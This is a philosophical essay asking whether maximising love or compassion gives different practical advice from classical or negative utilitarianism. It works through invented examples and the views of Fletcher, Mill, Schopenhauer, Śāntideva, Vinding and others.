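# Does maximising love or compassion give different practical advice from maximising happiness or minimising suffering?

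## Four goals and two ways to read them

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about ultimate value, meaning what is good for its own sake and makes other things worth pursuing. Classical utilitarians, such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, want to maximise happiness minus suffering, with everyone counting equally. Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering and give happiness no independent weight. Other people, many of them in religious traditions, value love or compassion most. Nearly all of them would comfort a crying child, so it is fair to ask whether the choice of goal changes what a person does.

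Suppose a woman has inherited £10,000 from an aunt who asked her to do some good with it. With the money, a hospice that has run out of morphine could buy enough for forty people dying in severe pain. A well-off town could put on free summer concerts for four thousand people. A father who works abroad could bring over his wife and a small daughter he has never met. The woman knows none of these people, and the money covers only one of the three options.

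### Happiness and suffering

In *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka explains that philosophers define happiness in at least two ways. Some mean clearly more pleasure than pain, and others mean satisfaction with one's life as a whole. Suffering covers physical and mental pain and distress, but in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding care mostly about its severe forms, such as torture or the grief of someone whose whole family has just been murdered.

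Let H stand for total happiness and S for total suffering. To get such totals one has to measure. On Hurka's account of pleasure and pain, how many there are, how long they last and how intense they are all count. Bentham worked with seven dimensions, including how certain a pleasure is and how soon it will come. William Frankena, in *Ethics*, concedes that the difficulties of measuring and balancing goods are real, and adds that they trouble anyone who accepts even a limited duty to promote good, so utilitarians do not face them alone. With that caveat the two goals are short enough to write as formulas:

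- Classical utilitarianism: maximise H − S.
- Negative utilitarianism: minimise S.

Both are forms of welfarism, the view that how good or bad an outcome is depends only on how well or badly individuals' lives go. The figures below are invented and use a unit that combines intensity, duration and number of people.

| Use of the £10,000 | Change in H | Change in S | Change in H − S |
|---|---|---|---|
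| Morphine for the hospice | +5 | −60 | +65 |
| Concerts | +80 | 0 | +80 |
| Reunion of the family | +30 | −15 | +45 |

A classical utilitarian who believed these figures would pay for the concerts, and a negative utilitarian would buy the morphine. Their disagreement depends on the size of the audience. Each of the four thousand listeners gains a fiftieth of a unit, so with fewer than 3,250 listeners the classical utilitarian would buy the morphine too. On a middle position, a pain is worse than a pleasure of the same intensity is good. Knutsson and Vinding call views roughly like this "weak negative". One simple version is to maximise H − wS, where w is greater than 1. With the table's figures, the morphine is the better choice once w exceeds 1.25.

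### Love, compassion and empathy

People say they love ice cream, their children and justice. In *On an Analytic Definition of Love*, Tyler VanderWeele (2023) sorts these uses by what the lover wants. Unitive love is a disposition to desire something, or union with it, as an end or as a source of delight. Contributory love is "a disposition toward desiring good for a particular object for its own sake". A sudden rush of goodwill is not contributory love, because a disposition must be somewhat consistent. Helpful action isn't enough either, so a doctor who treats patients well only because it is his job does not love them.

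Attachment is love for particular people, and it usually contains both of VanderWeele's desires. The father wants his daughter to thrive and wants to be with her. Agape is goodwill towards any person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), Christian writers came to use the word for a love that does not depend on the merits of its object, and some modern authors contrast it sharply with eros, a desire that does depend on them. The theologian Oliver O'Donovan, in *Love in Christian Ethics*, warns against basing that contrast on Greek vocabulary. Origen, in the third century, held that the two words meant the same thing, and O'Donovan attributes the New Testament's preference for agape to an idiom of communities that spoke both Greek and Hebrew.

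For the bequest, the scope of the love matters more than the history of the word. Agape extends to all forty patients, whereas the woman is attached to none of them unless one is her brother. According to O'Donovan, Christian writers have long tried to explain love of neighbour as universal and equal regard while still allowing for special ties to family, friends and fellow believers.

Compassion is concern for someone who suffers, with a wish that the suffering end. Unlike empathy, it need not include sharing the pain. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025) describes empathy as feeling with another person and compassion as feeling for them. Someone who empathises observes or imagines another person's feeling, comes to feel something similar as a result, and knows that the feeling came from that person.

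People can empathise with joy as well as pain, as Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014) point out in *Empathy and compassion*. Compassion is narrower because it is appropriate only when its object is faring badly in some way. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* uses this restriction to distinguish compassion from a general concern that others do well. A person with agape can therefore be glad to give contented people a concert, but compassion for them would not be appropriate.

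Empathic distress is pain felt at another's pain, and it can occur without any wish to help. As Singer describes it, the onlooker distinguishes less clearly between herself and the other person, feels the suffering as her own, and often wants to withdraw. A visitor to the hospice who hurries out because she cannot bear the groaning may feel only empathic distress. A less upset visitor who wants the groaning to stop for the patient's sake and goes to look for a nurse is showing compassion.

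Alfred Archer, writing on the blog A Philosopher's Take in 2018, instead defines compassion as sharing another person's unpleasant feelings through imagining their suffering, which is close to what Singer calls empathy. On Archer's definition, any increase in total compassion also increases S. On Singer's, a compassionate person may feel sorrow, but she may also feel warmth, and she need not share the patient's pain.

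### Doing as love would, or making more of it

"Maximise love" can mean two things. On the guide reading, it means doing what a loving or compassionate person would want done. On the quantity reading, it means making the total amount of love (L) or compassion (C) in the world as large as possible. The quantity reading has the same form as the utilitarian goals.

Christian moralists who appeal to love usually mean something like the guide reading. In a student essay on agape, Zacharie Chiron describes an ethics in which one sets aside any rule that commands something other than the most loving act. Some equate universal love with utilitarianism, and Frankena lists Joseph Fletcher, who called his view "situation ethics", among the act-utilitarians. Good intentions are not enough on this reading, because the guide has to be someone who loves well. VanderWeele imagines a mother who gives in to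 her son's every whim and feeds him sweets because she sincerely believes this is good for him. She loves him, but not well, because she lacks the knowledge to secure the good she wants for him.

The quantity reading resembles real proposals to increase love and measure it. In a piece for the Global Faculty Initiative, VanderWeele hopes that new measures of love of neighbour, stranger and enemy will help people promote love within society, and perhaps one day inform public health and public policy. His argument for more contributory love is largely instrumental. He argues that if each person seeks the good of others, people will probably attain that good more effectively. Treating L as an ultimate value goes further, and the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart was an early example of someone who gave love value in itself.

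In another of VanderWeele's cases, a man serving a life sentence abroad is cut off from his wife, who has three months to live. He can do nothing for her, and she will never learn what he feels, but he still loves her. Anyone who counts love as an ultimate value has to include his love in the total even if it improves neither of their lives, and therefore rejects welfarism.

The woman with the £10,000 can now draw conflicting advice from the same two words. If she asks what a loving stranger would want done, the obvious answer is the morphine, because forty people are in agony, while the people of the town have nothing wrong with them and the family's separation is sad but bearable. If she asks where her money would add most to L, she has reason to buy the air fares, because the reunion gives a father and daughter who have never met the chance to love each other, while morphine eases pain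 without creating any bond. Someone could reason in this second way without loving anybody.

The example assumes that relieving pain would not produce enough love to make the two readings agree about the morphine. It might, because patients who are free of pain may talk to their families again, and some of the love that follows would count towards L.

Compassion is hard to count because researchers treat it as both a passing state and a lasting trait, as the scoping review *Measures of empathy and compassion* explains. If C is a total of states, the morphine lowers it, because the nurses no longer have their patients' agony to respond to. If C is a total of traits, it stays the same, because the nurses are as compassionate as before.

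### What is good, how to decide and what to feel

A person who says love is the goal may be answering a question about what is good, how to choose, or which motives to have. Love could easily be the right answer to one of these questions but not to the others.

Hurka separates the theory of value, which concerns states of affairs, from the theory of the right, which concerns actions. Pain from an unforeseeable accident is bad, though nobody did wrong. Consequentialists connect the two theories by holding that one should always bring about the best outcome. Frankena rejects this connection, using a case from Joseph Butler and W. D. Ross. Two acts each produce 100 more units of good than evil, but one of them involves breaking a promise. A consistent act-utilitarian must call both acts right, but Frankena thinks it clear that only the act that breaks no promise is right. If the woman had already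 promised the father his tickets, two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what she should do.

Love and compassion can also enter the theory of value. Hurka discusses the idea that virtues are higher-level goods, consisting of fitting attitudes to other goods and evils, such as sorrow at another's pain. For a strict hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, a torturer's delight in his victim's agony makes the situation better than if he felt nothing, and sorrow would make it worse. Hurka thinks the opposite is plainly correct, and that compassion is good in this case and sadism is bad.

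A decision criterion is the test an agent uses to choose, and it may differ from what makes the outcome good. Frankena calls it impracticable to calculate the effects of every act afresh, so most act-utilitarians allow rules of thumb drawn from experience. The woman might believe that only H − S matters and still decide by the rule "treat the worst pain first", because she can roughly estimate the patients' pain but not how much four thousand strangers enjoy a concert. If she relies on the pain scores patients report to nurses, she is using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Someone who wanted to raise L would need a proxy too, perhaps a survey asking people whether they feel loved.

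In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Robert Adams (1976) quotes Sidgwick's remark that universal happiness can be the ultimate standard even if universal benevolence is not the only right motive or always the best one. So a utilitarian may well want the father to dote on his own daughter and never think about total happiness.

The guide reading is primarily a criterion for making decisions. It leaves open what a loving person considers good for the people she loves, so two loving people could disagree about that. The quantity reading is a claim about value, and people who accept it still have to work out how to make decisions and what to feel.

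### When a difference is practical

Two goals give different practical advice if they lead to different rankings of the options in some realistic choice. The comparison has to hold beliefs about the facts fixed, because two negative utilitarians who disagree about whether the hospice will get its morphine may spend the money differently even though they share a goal.

By this standard, goals can give the same advice most of the time and still differ. Hurka compares hedonism with the theory that a person's good lies in getting what he desires. People often desire pleasure, so the two theories often give the same advice, but they can disagree when someone wants something else more. At the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers so he could think clearly. A single patient like him in the hospice makes the difference practical, because a hedonist has a reason to press morphine on him and a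 desire theorist has a reason to leave him alone.

The word "realistic" excludes some famous examples. Knutsson and Vinding quote Hurka's 2010 objection that a negative utilitarian ought to create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Hurka calls this absurd. The example may be a good objection to the theory of value, but nobody has ever had to make that choice, so it cannot by itself show that negative and classical utilitarians should live differently. Donors do face choices like the one between morphine and concerts.

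A difference in motive alone does not meet the standard. If one doctor prescribes a dose out of love and another prescribes the same dose out of duty, their patients get the same treatment. But VanderWeele says that people often act on their strongest desires, especially when they have little time to reason, so the two doctors would probably prescribe different doses sometimes.

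## Doing what love asks, and when that means maximising happiness

Some people who take love as their guide conclude that they ought to be utilitarians. Darklight (2014), in *True Love*, a Valentine's Day post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, put the idea in one line: "Utilitarianism is Agape Love applied to everyone equally." Darklight defines agape as a will to maximise the happiness of the beloved, who can be anyone. A person who has this will towards everybody, and equally, seems bound to want the greatest total happiness. (Others make a parallel claim about compassion and the reduction of suffering.)

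The argument is easier to check as a formula. Let h₁ be the first person's happiness minus her suffering, and let w₁ be the weight that a loving person gives it, and so on for everyone else. The loving person then chooses whatever makes this sum largest:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

If every weight is the same positive number w, the sum is w × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ), which is w times the classical utilitarian's H − S. Multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the loving person and the classical utilitarian always make the same choice.

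Doing what love asks means maximising happiness only if the loving person wants nothing for people except happiness, gives everyone the same weight, and combines her wishes for different people by adding them. She could reject any of these assumptions and still love people.

### Mill and Fletcher

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill finds "the complete spirit of the ethics of utility" in the golden rule, and he counts loving one's neighbour as oneself as part of the utilitarian ideal. He has already defined right actions as those that tend to promote happiness, so he is not deriving utilitarianism from love. He is reminding his critics that he means everyone's happiness and not just the agent's own. He thinks a utilitarian must be as impartial between her own happiness and other people's as a disinterested and benevolent spectator would be. The command to love one's neighbour as oneself requires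 that impartiality if "as" means "as much as", because someone who gives each neighbour the same weight as herself also gives all her neighbours the same weight as one another.

But "as" may not mean "as much as". Joseph Fletcher's *Situation Ethics* (1966) lists four interpretations of the command: love your neighbour just as much as yourself, in addition to yourself, in the way you ought to love yourself, or instead of yourself. Only the first gives you and your neighbour equal weight. Under the second, for example, you could love your neighbour and still love yourself ten times more.

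Fletcher, an American Episcopal priest, brought love and utility closer together than Mill did. He held that love is the only thing good in itself, and that it is a matter of will, so we can love people we dislike. He thought a loving person has to calculate because everybody has many neighbours, and he proposed a coalition with utilitarianism. His "agapeic calculus" aims at "the greatest amount of neighbor welfare for the largest number of neighbors possible". In his view, a doctor with only one unit of blood plasma should give it to a young mother of three and not to an old drunk, since that serves more people. Someone who can carry only one person out of a burning building should leave his own father behind and save a medical genius who has found the cure for a common fatal disease. Fletcher even sides with the disciples against Jesus, as the Gospels tell the story, when they object that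 the costly ointment a woman used on him could have helped the poor.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Fletcher's Situation Ethics* calls Fletcher's book badly argued and says that philosophers neither discuss it widely nor respect it. The wording of his calculus is loose. If one programme gives a total of 100 units of welfare to ten people and another gives a total of 90 units to ninety people, the first produces more welfare and the second reaches more people, and Fletcher has no rule for choosing between them. He also describes the goal as "the most love possible in every situation", which sounds like maximising the quantity of love, although his examples are about lives and welfare.

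Adams (1988) complains in *Christian Liberty* that Christians who reject legalism often end up with irrationalism or act utilitarianism. An act-utilitarian could accept most of Fletcher's verdicts, but Fletcher differs from Mill on how much a person's own good counts. He lets a person consider her own good only for her neighbours' sake, which, taken literally, gives her own happiness a weight of zero. A nurse who would get 10 units of happiness from a holiday should then give it up so that a colleague can gain 1, provided she nurses no worse for it. Mill regards a sacrifice that does not increase total happiness as wasted, so he would tell her to take the holiday.

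### How much each person counts

Suppose a father has £300 to spare. He could spend it on his daughter's school trip, which would give her 4 units of happiness, or on a hearing aid for a stranger, who would gain 10. The figures are again invented.

| Use of the £300 | Gain in happiness | Weighted gain if both count equally | Weighted gain if the daughter counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
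| School trip for his daughter | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Hearing aid for a stranger | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights, the father buys the hearing aid. If his daughter's weight is above 2.5 (10 ÷ 4), for example 3, he pays for the trip instead. His choice changes even though he has learnt nothing new about the trip or the hearing aid.

One person who replied to Darklight had faced this problem with his girlfriend. After he explained utilitarianism to her, she asked whether he would rather hurt her or two pigs, if each pig would feel the same pain as she would. He answered that his calculations would tell him to hurt her but that his heart would probably win. This somewhat hurt her feelings. In the formula's terms, she wanted a weight of more than 2. Another poster argued that if a man feels his girlfriend's pain as his own, hurting her makes two humans suffer, so the options are equal without any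 change to the weights. This is ingenious, but it protects her only by counting her boyfriend's pain, and with three pigs the calculation would again favour hurting her.

Darklight has a better defence of equal weights. Making someone very happy requires knowing them well, which takes years. People may therefore produce more happiness if each specialises in one partner than if everyone tries to please everybody. Mill similarly thinks that only one person in a thousand has the power to be a public benefactor, and that the rest usually need to attend only to the happiness of a few people. On this view, a utilitarian can spend most of his time on his own family while caring equally about everyone.

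The defence works better for time and attention than for money. As one poster replied, nearly everyone wants not to be hungry or in pain, and a donor can help with that without knowing a person's tastes. The father can buy the stranger a hearing aid without knowing them well. Mill's exception also covers far more people now that anyone with a bank account can pay for treatment abroad.

It is hard to derive equal weights for different people from love alone. Someone can have what VanderWeele calls contributory love for two people and still love one much more than the other. According to the theologian Paul Ramsey, in a passage reprinted in peped's *Extract 5* (2012), Sidgwick treated benevolence as a sub-case of justice, which he defined as "treating similar cases similarly". If the equal weights come from justice, then love is not enough by itself to lead to utilitarianism.

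Christian ethicists disagree about the weights too. *Love in Contemporary Christian Ethics* (1995), a review article, contrasts writers such as Gene Outka, who argue for either weighing oneself and others equally or putting oneself second, with writers such as Stephen Post, who give friendship, marriage and other close relationships a high status. One poster on Felicifia thought that altruistic love must be impartial, because anyone who puts one person's happiness first is really attending to his own feelings about her. That doesn't seem to follow, since the father's feelings may explain why he favours his daughter, but he wants her to enjoy the trip. This leaves open whether such partiality is part of love or only usually comes with it.

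### Adding people up

A mother loves her two sons equally. She can send the elder on a music course, which would give him 10 units of happiness and his brother none, or pay for ordinary lessons for both, which would give them 4 each. The course produces more happiness in total, 10 units against 8, but many loving mothers would choose the lessons.

She need not be favouring the younger boy. She might think that a gain matters more when it goes to whichever boy would otherwise have less and, for instance, add the square roots of their gains instead of the gains themselves. The course then scores about 3.2 and the lessons 4. Swapping the boys' names would not change her decision, so she still treats them equally. Her reasoning also differs from the familiar point that an extra pound does less for someone who already has plenty, because the figures measure happiness, not money.

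The same issue arises with the £10,000 bequest. On the earlier figures, a woman who loved everyone equally and added up their happiness would pay for the concerts rather than the morphine. But if she compared the people one at a time, she would find that each patient gains about eighty times as much as each listener.

Religious critics of effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the resources available, sometimes object to adding up benefits across people at all. In the foreword to Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer's *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), the philosopher Lara Buchak reports a common worry among Christians she spoke to. They feared that maximising the number of lives saved treats humanity as a mass to weigh and measure, and leaves no room to love a neighbour as an individual who deserves attention whatever it costs to help him.

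Fletcher answered a similar view in Tolstoy, who thought love is concerned only with the person in front of you. Fletcher imagines a doctor who is hurrying to an overturned bus when he sees a motorist crash into a wall. He says Tolstoy would have the doctor stop. This is a good objection because the passengers on the bus are individuals too, and the doctor does not love them any better by refusing to count them. But it does not show that he should add up benefits of every size. One can agree that he should drive on to the bus and still deny that enough concertgoers could outweigh a dying patient.

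### Does love say how to share things out?

William Frankena called ethical theories based on love "agapism". In "Love and Principle in Christian Ethics" (1964), he distinguished these theories by how they connect love with rules. An act-agapist asks what the most loving act would be in each situation, while a rule-agapist asks which rules would best express love and then follows them. He also considered mixed views, in which love is one basic principle among others.

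Frankena's own theory of obligation in *Ethics* combines a principle of beneficence with a principle of justice, which he understands as equality. O'Meara (2025), in *Evaluating Joseph Fletcher's Affirmation*, reports Frankena's view that neither love nor equal treatment can be reduced to the other. The mother's choice helps to explain why. If loving her sons means only wanting to do them good, then giving 8 units to one boy is as loving as giving 4 to each, since both do 8 units of good. Someone who thinks the equal division is better needs another reason. Applying love to rules instead of acts does not help, because the mother would still have to decide how a loving rule divides things.

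Fletcher denies there is any gap to fill, because he thinks justice is simply love distributed. He retells a story about an Indian who was deeply in debt, inherited a fortune and gave it to the poor without paying his creditors. Fletcher says the man failed in agape and was therefore unjust. The agapeic calculus does not obviously support this, because the poor may well have gained more than the creditors lost. Not paying the debts might make lenders less willing to help the next borrower, but Fletcher does not work that out. His verdict looks more like an ordinary judgement that people should pay their debts.

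A utilitarian could defend the larger total more directly by asking the mother which option she would want if she had an equal chance of being either son. The music course would give her an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, more than the guaranteed 4 from the other option. But neither boy faces this gamble. If she chooses the course, the younger son will certainly get nothing, and she will have to explain that to him.

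The best reply to Frankena is that she loves each boy separately. Her love for the younger one gives her a reason to help him that making his brother happier does not satisfy. So loving them both already involves caring how things go for each, which is a concern about distribution. I think this would answer the charge that love is indifferent to how good things are shared, but it requires giving up the equation of love with utilitarianism. It also leaves her without an exact rule. She could add square roots, help the worse-off boy first or insist on equal shares, but Frankena could say that any of these relies on a principle of justice.

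Ramsey also tried to make love the basic principle of ethics. *Love as the Basic Moral Principle in Paul Ramsey's Ethics* concludes that he has not shown that the principle can generate substantive moral judgements. The formula "do the loving thing" does not determine who gets the money until someone has decided what to count, how much each person weighs and how to combine the results.

### What else a loving person wants

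Wanting what is good for someone may involve more than wanting her to be happy. A young woman has wanted to play the cello since she was six. She would have 10 units of happiness as a contented accountant and 8 as a cellist who worries about the rent. Her mother could love her and still hope that she becomes a cellist.

Darklight allows for this by inviting readers to replace happiness with preferences. That fits the cellist, but another poster raised the case of a sadist. Someone who wants to satisfy preferences has to give some weight to the sadist's wish to hurt real people, whereas a hedonist could connect him to a virtual-reality machine in which he enjoys hurting victims who do not exist. The poster meant this as a point in hedonism's favour, and assumed for the sake of argument that compassion would not make the man happier. But the sadist's mother would hardly be satisfied to see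 him in the machine, because she would want him to stop enjoying cruelty.

Fletcher's example of an addict is less of a problem for utilitarians. He says that someone acting from Christian love cannot give an addict heroin just because he wants it, though a doctor might give it as part of a cure. A utilitarian who considers the addict's happiness over his whole life will normally agree.

Mill tries to make happiness broad enough to include good character. He thinks some pleasures are better in quality than others, and that the better ones are those decidedly preferred by almost everyone who knows both kinds. He says it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and attributes this to a sense of dignity, which he considers essential to the happiness of people who have it strongly. He allows that a noble character may not always make its owner happier, but has no doubt that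 it makes other people happier.

This covers most of what parents hope for when they want their children to be good, but it fits less well when being good benefits nobody. Suppose an official refuses a bribe and loses his job, and his successor takes the bribe the next day. The official's mother may be glad for his sake that he refused. Mill can reply that his self-respect is part of his happiness. But if he regrets his honesty every day, that reply is no longer convincing, and Mill would have to call the sacrifice wasted.

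The formula could instead use a broader measure of welfare in place of h. If success in a cherished project is worth 5 units in itself, the cellist's life scores 13 and the accountant's scores 10. A person who loves everyone equally and adds up this kind of welfare is a utilitarian in a wide sense, but her advice differs from that of a classical utilitarian, who would prefer accountancy. However, if welfare includes whatever a loving person wants for someone, then loving people want welfare by definition, and the equation doesn't help anyone decide whether to encourage the cello.

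The desire for a loved one's company is harder to fit into maximising happiness. *The Just Limits of Love* (2023) describes a debate between theologians who identify love with benevolence and others who defend mutual love, in which a person both loves and seeks to be loved. Ramsey dismissed the second view as a poorer reading of the New Testament. *Pure Love* (Adams, 1980) explains that the seventeenth-century archbishop François Fénelon likewise contrasted pure charity towards God with a desiring love.

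Suppose a man would gain 6 units of happiness by emigrating and his mother would lose 4 by missing him. If their happiness counts equally, maximising happiness means he should go, and a benevolent mother may well tell him so. But if a pill could stop her missing him, she would probably refuse it, because she wants to see her son, not just to stop feeling sad. A broader theory can count close relationships as part of both people's welfare, which would give her a reason to spend £1,500 on a visit even if the pill were cheaper.

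One has to know the person to know about a cello or a bribe. In a chapter of Roser and colleagues' book, Mara-Daria Cojocaru draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch to make a related distinction between public and private life. She argues that simple, uncontroversial ideas of the good are enough in public life, where utilitarian norms seem relevant, but that the good in private life is more complex and people discover it only by looking closely at a particular person or relationship. The woman with the £10,000 has never met the patients and does not know what any of them still hopes to do, but she can be fairly sure that they want the pain to stop.

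## Whether compassion is only the wish to reduce suffering

A negative utilitarian with £10,000 would buy the morphine, and so would most compassionate people. This may be because compassion simply is the wish to reduce suffering. If so, anyone who takes compassion as her guide should be a negative utilitarian. The argument has four steps:

1. Compassion is concern for someone who suffers.
2. It includes a wish that the suffering end, and ending the suffering satisfies the wish.
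3. An impartially compassionate person has this wish for everyone.
4. Her goal is therefore the least total suffering.

The opening step is true by definition on Tania Singer's account of compassion, though some philosophers use the word more widely. The claim about what satisfies the wish is mostly right. A nurse wants a patient's pain to stop for his sake, and she would be horrified if it stopped because somebody had given him a fatal overdose he never asked for. A world with no suffering because nobody lives there raises the same problem on a larger scale. Impartiality is an addition, since people's compassion often lacks it.

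The hardest step to justify is the one from wanting to relieve everyone's suffering to wanting to minimise the total. For example, a doctor might have two patients and a choice between two treatment plans. One plan leaves the first patient with 9 units of pain and the second with none, and the other leaves each with 5. The totals are 9 and 10, so a negative utilitarian prefers the unequal plan. The doctor wishes that both patients were free of pain, but neither plan achieves that, and she can't work out from her wish alone which plan is worse. Under Richard Ryder's "painism", which Magnus Vinding (2020) describes in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, we should focus mainly on whoever suffers most, so the equal plan is better.

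### Schopenhauer and Śāntideva

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argues in *On the Basis of Morality* (1841) that compassion is the source of all morality. He claims that every act aims at somebody's well-being or suffering. If an act aims at the agent's own, it is egoistic and has no moral worth. An act therefore has moral worth only when another person's well-being or suffering moves the agent directly, as her own usually does. This requires her to identify with the other person to some extent, a process Schopenhauer calls compassion. He thinks it happens every day but is also the great mystery of ethics.

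Schopenhauer thinks compassion can only be a wish to relieve suffering, because he believes pleasure is only the removal of a pain or a want. He says a contented stranger leaves us indifferent, and we can be glad about other people's good fortune only if we felt sorry for them before or they are our friends or relations. If he is right, we can't promote happiness separately from relieving suffering, so reducing suffering is all anyone can do for others.

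Schopenhauer's view that pleasure is only relief from suffering is hard to accept. He mentions that Plato made exceptions for sweet smells and intellectual enjoyment, and these are a problem for him. A man who smells jasmine as he walks past a garden was not suffering from its absence. Schopenhauer could reply that the man was bored, since he counts boredom as suffering, but people also enjoy jasmine when they are not bored. And if the garden's owner cuts the man a sprig, she seems to want him to enjoy it, without thinking of any trouble he might be in.

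One reason for adding up different people's suffering comes from Śāntideva, a Buddhist monk and poet of the seventh and eighth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, his two major works may be Buddhism's most significant contribution to ethical theory. *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that everyone experiences suffering and happiness equally, and that he should look after others as he does himself. He bases this partly on the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self. If there are no selves, pain has no owner, so there is no reason to prevent mine before yours and no obvious objection to adding the two together.

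This "ownerless suffering" argument would settle the doctor's choice in favour of the smaller total. Śāntideva may not have written it, because the passages on ownerless suffering that Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) discuss appear to be later insertions, but it could be sound whoever wrote it. However, it fits badly with the idea that compassion is concern *for someone*. It also applies equally to happiness, so if it works, it shows that we should add up suffering across people but gives no reason to leave happiness out of the sum.

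The same is true of the best-known utilitarian reading of Śāntideva. Charles Goodman, in *Consequences of Compassion*, holds that every version of Buddhist ethics treats the welfare of sentient beings as the only source of moral obligations. Welfare normally includes happiness, so on this reading compassion leads towards H − S. According to Amod Lele's *Śāntideva vs. Singer* (2017), Goodman has called Śāntideva "the world's first utilitarian". Lele, who argued against Goodman in a Princeton debate (*Video debate Śāntideva utilitarian or eudaimonist*, 2022), thinks Śāntideva is a eudaimonist, someone who bases ethics on the agent's own flourishing. The disagreement affects practice less than one might expect. Even on Lele's reading, as he explains in *Honing in on a disagreement* (2023), Śāntideva thinks it better, though not obligatory, to give money to starving children far away than to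 buy toys for one's own.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Vinding can allow that happiness is real and good. But under his "principle of sympathy for intense suffering", our first priority should be to minimise suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable and judges that no good could outweigh. By "unbearable", he means that she cannot consent to it however hard she tries.

Vinding reaches this principle by considering people whose judgements conflict. Someone in agony may be certain that nothing could make up for it, while someone in ecstasy might be equally certain that her joy outweighs any agony. They cannot both be right, and he sides with the person in agony because that person is the worst off. He thinks siding with the happy person would be profoundly unsympathetic.

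One of his examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was 25 when a gas explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated Cowart for fourteen months while he asked them to let him die. He later became a lawyer, married and described himself as happy, but he still wished he had died instead of going through the treatment. His judgement is hard to dismiss because he had experienced both the agony and the happiness.

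The principle also covers people who later change their minds, because its conditions need only be met for a moment. A woman in labour may feel that nothing could be worth this pain, then think the opposite the next morning. It isn't clear that a compassionate friend has to treat her first judgement as final.

Even if Vinding is right, his goal differs from minimising total suffering. He accepts that, in theory, a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any length of suffering that the sufferer thinks some good could outweigh. Negative utilitarians who add up intensity and duration would say the milder suffering is worse if it lasts long enough. In practice the two goals are closer because, as Vinding points out, prolonged pain often becomes unbearable, and outsiders can seldom tell when it has.

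### A person or a total

A nurse who feels compassion for the patient in front of her can still count patients who are in equal pain, just as Fletcher's doctor counts the passengers on the bus. So the fact that nobody feels compassion for the number S doesn't show that compassion has nothing to do with totals.

The objection is stronger when the pains are unequal. Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) describes a choice between releasing one person from a torture chamber and curing the migraines of several thousand others. Release would raise her welfare from 1 to 20, and the cure would raise each migraine sufferer's from 20 to 21. With 5,000 migraine sufferers, the cure brings 5,000 units of relief and release brings 19, so a negative utilitarian has to leave her in the chamber. Crisp finds this counterintuitive and thinks that, although numbers matter, the size of the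 benefit to each person can outweigh them. Someone who imagines herself in each person's place, one at a time, will probably agree, since no one has more at stake than the person in the chamber.

### Losses that nobody feels

People sometimes feel compassion for a person who is not suffering. For example, a historian loses most of his memory to a brain injury and is now cheerful all day, but his sister feels deeply sorry for him. A new treatment would restore part of his memory, along with the knowledge of what he has lost. If all that matters is how much he suffers, she should refuse it, but she may well want him to have it.

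Her attitude is partly explained by Martha Nussbaum's account in *Compassion*, on which compassion involves judgements. The compassionate person thinks that misfortune can strike people through no fault of their own, and that what they lose, such as a child, their freedom or their health, matters deeply to how well their lives go. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome thought these judgements false. They held that only a person's reason and moral choices really matter, so a good person cannot be seriously harmed, and compassion insults people by implying otherwise. Despite this disagreement, both Nussbaum and the Stoics take compassion to be about the loss, and the historian has lost a great deal, whatever he feels.

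The judgements can also be missing when someone suffers a lot. A man might be miserable for a month because his neighbour bought a better car. His misery counts towards S like anyone else's, but few people will think he has lost anything important.

Someone who thinks compassion is only the wish to reduce suffering can reply that the sister feels pity or love, and that compassion in the strict sense requires suffering. Crisp can bring himself to feel what he believes is compassion for contented animals, because their lives offer them so little, but he admits that "pity" may describe it better. J. M. E. McTaggart, who thought love was valuable in itself, is said to have pitied his cat for being a cat. The narrower definition keeps the claim about compassion true, but the sister has the same reason to choose the treatment whether she calls her feeling compassion or pity.

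### Causing suffering to prevent more

Suppose a painful experiment on an unwilling man would cause him 40 units of suffering and lead to a drug that spares ten other people 6 units each. If the experiment had no other effects, total suffering would fall by 20, so a negative utilitarian should approve of it. Many compassionate people would refuse to do it.

Schopenhauer's theory gives them some support. He says that compassion in its lower degree stops me from causing suffering, and that only its higher degree moves me to help. He compares the lower degree to a fence around the other person. The rule "harm no one" arises from this lower degree, and people of noble character hold it as a settled principle because the feeling would often come too late.

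But the ten people are suffering too, and compassion for them is a reason to go ahead. Śāntideva says that if one being's suffering ends the suffering of many, a person with compassion "for others and himself" must bring that suffering about. The words "and himself" suggest that this person takes on the suffering himself, which is much easier to defend than forcing it on a stranger. *Schopenhauer, Buddhism, and Compassion* finds close parallels between Schopenhauer and Śāntideva, and rejects the Kantian view that helping people can never override strict duties to others.

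So a firm ban on the experiment needs something besides compassion, such as a right not to be used in this way, or evidence that a rule against such experiments prevents more suffering than it allows. Vinding defends non-violence in the second way, since he thinks that successful efforts to reduce suffering will almost certainly require it.

Compassion and negative utilitarianism agree more easily when the gain from one person's suffering is happiness for others. David Cartwright (2008) begins *Compassion and Solidarity with Sufferers* with a thought experiment by William James, in which millions of people live in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul is tortured in solitude. James thought accepting this bargain would be hideous. A negative utilitarian also rejects it if the millions would otherwise be free of suffering, while a classical utilitarian has to accept it if the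 happiness is great enough.

### Goodwill towards people who are not suffering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* says that Buddhism teaches people to develop "lovingkindness and compassion for all beings". Buddhist teachers also recommend taking joy in other people's joy. If compassion covered all of goodwill, people would not need to cultivate lovingkindness and joy separately.

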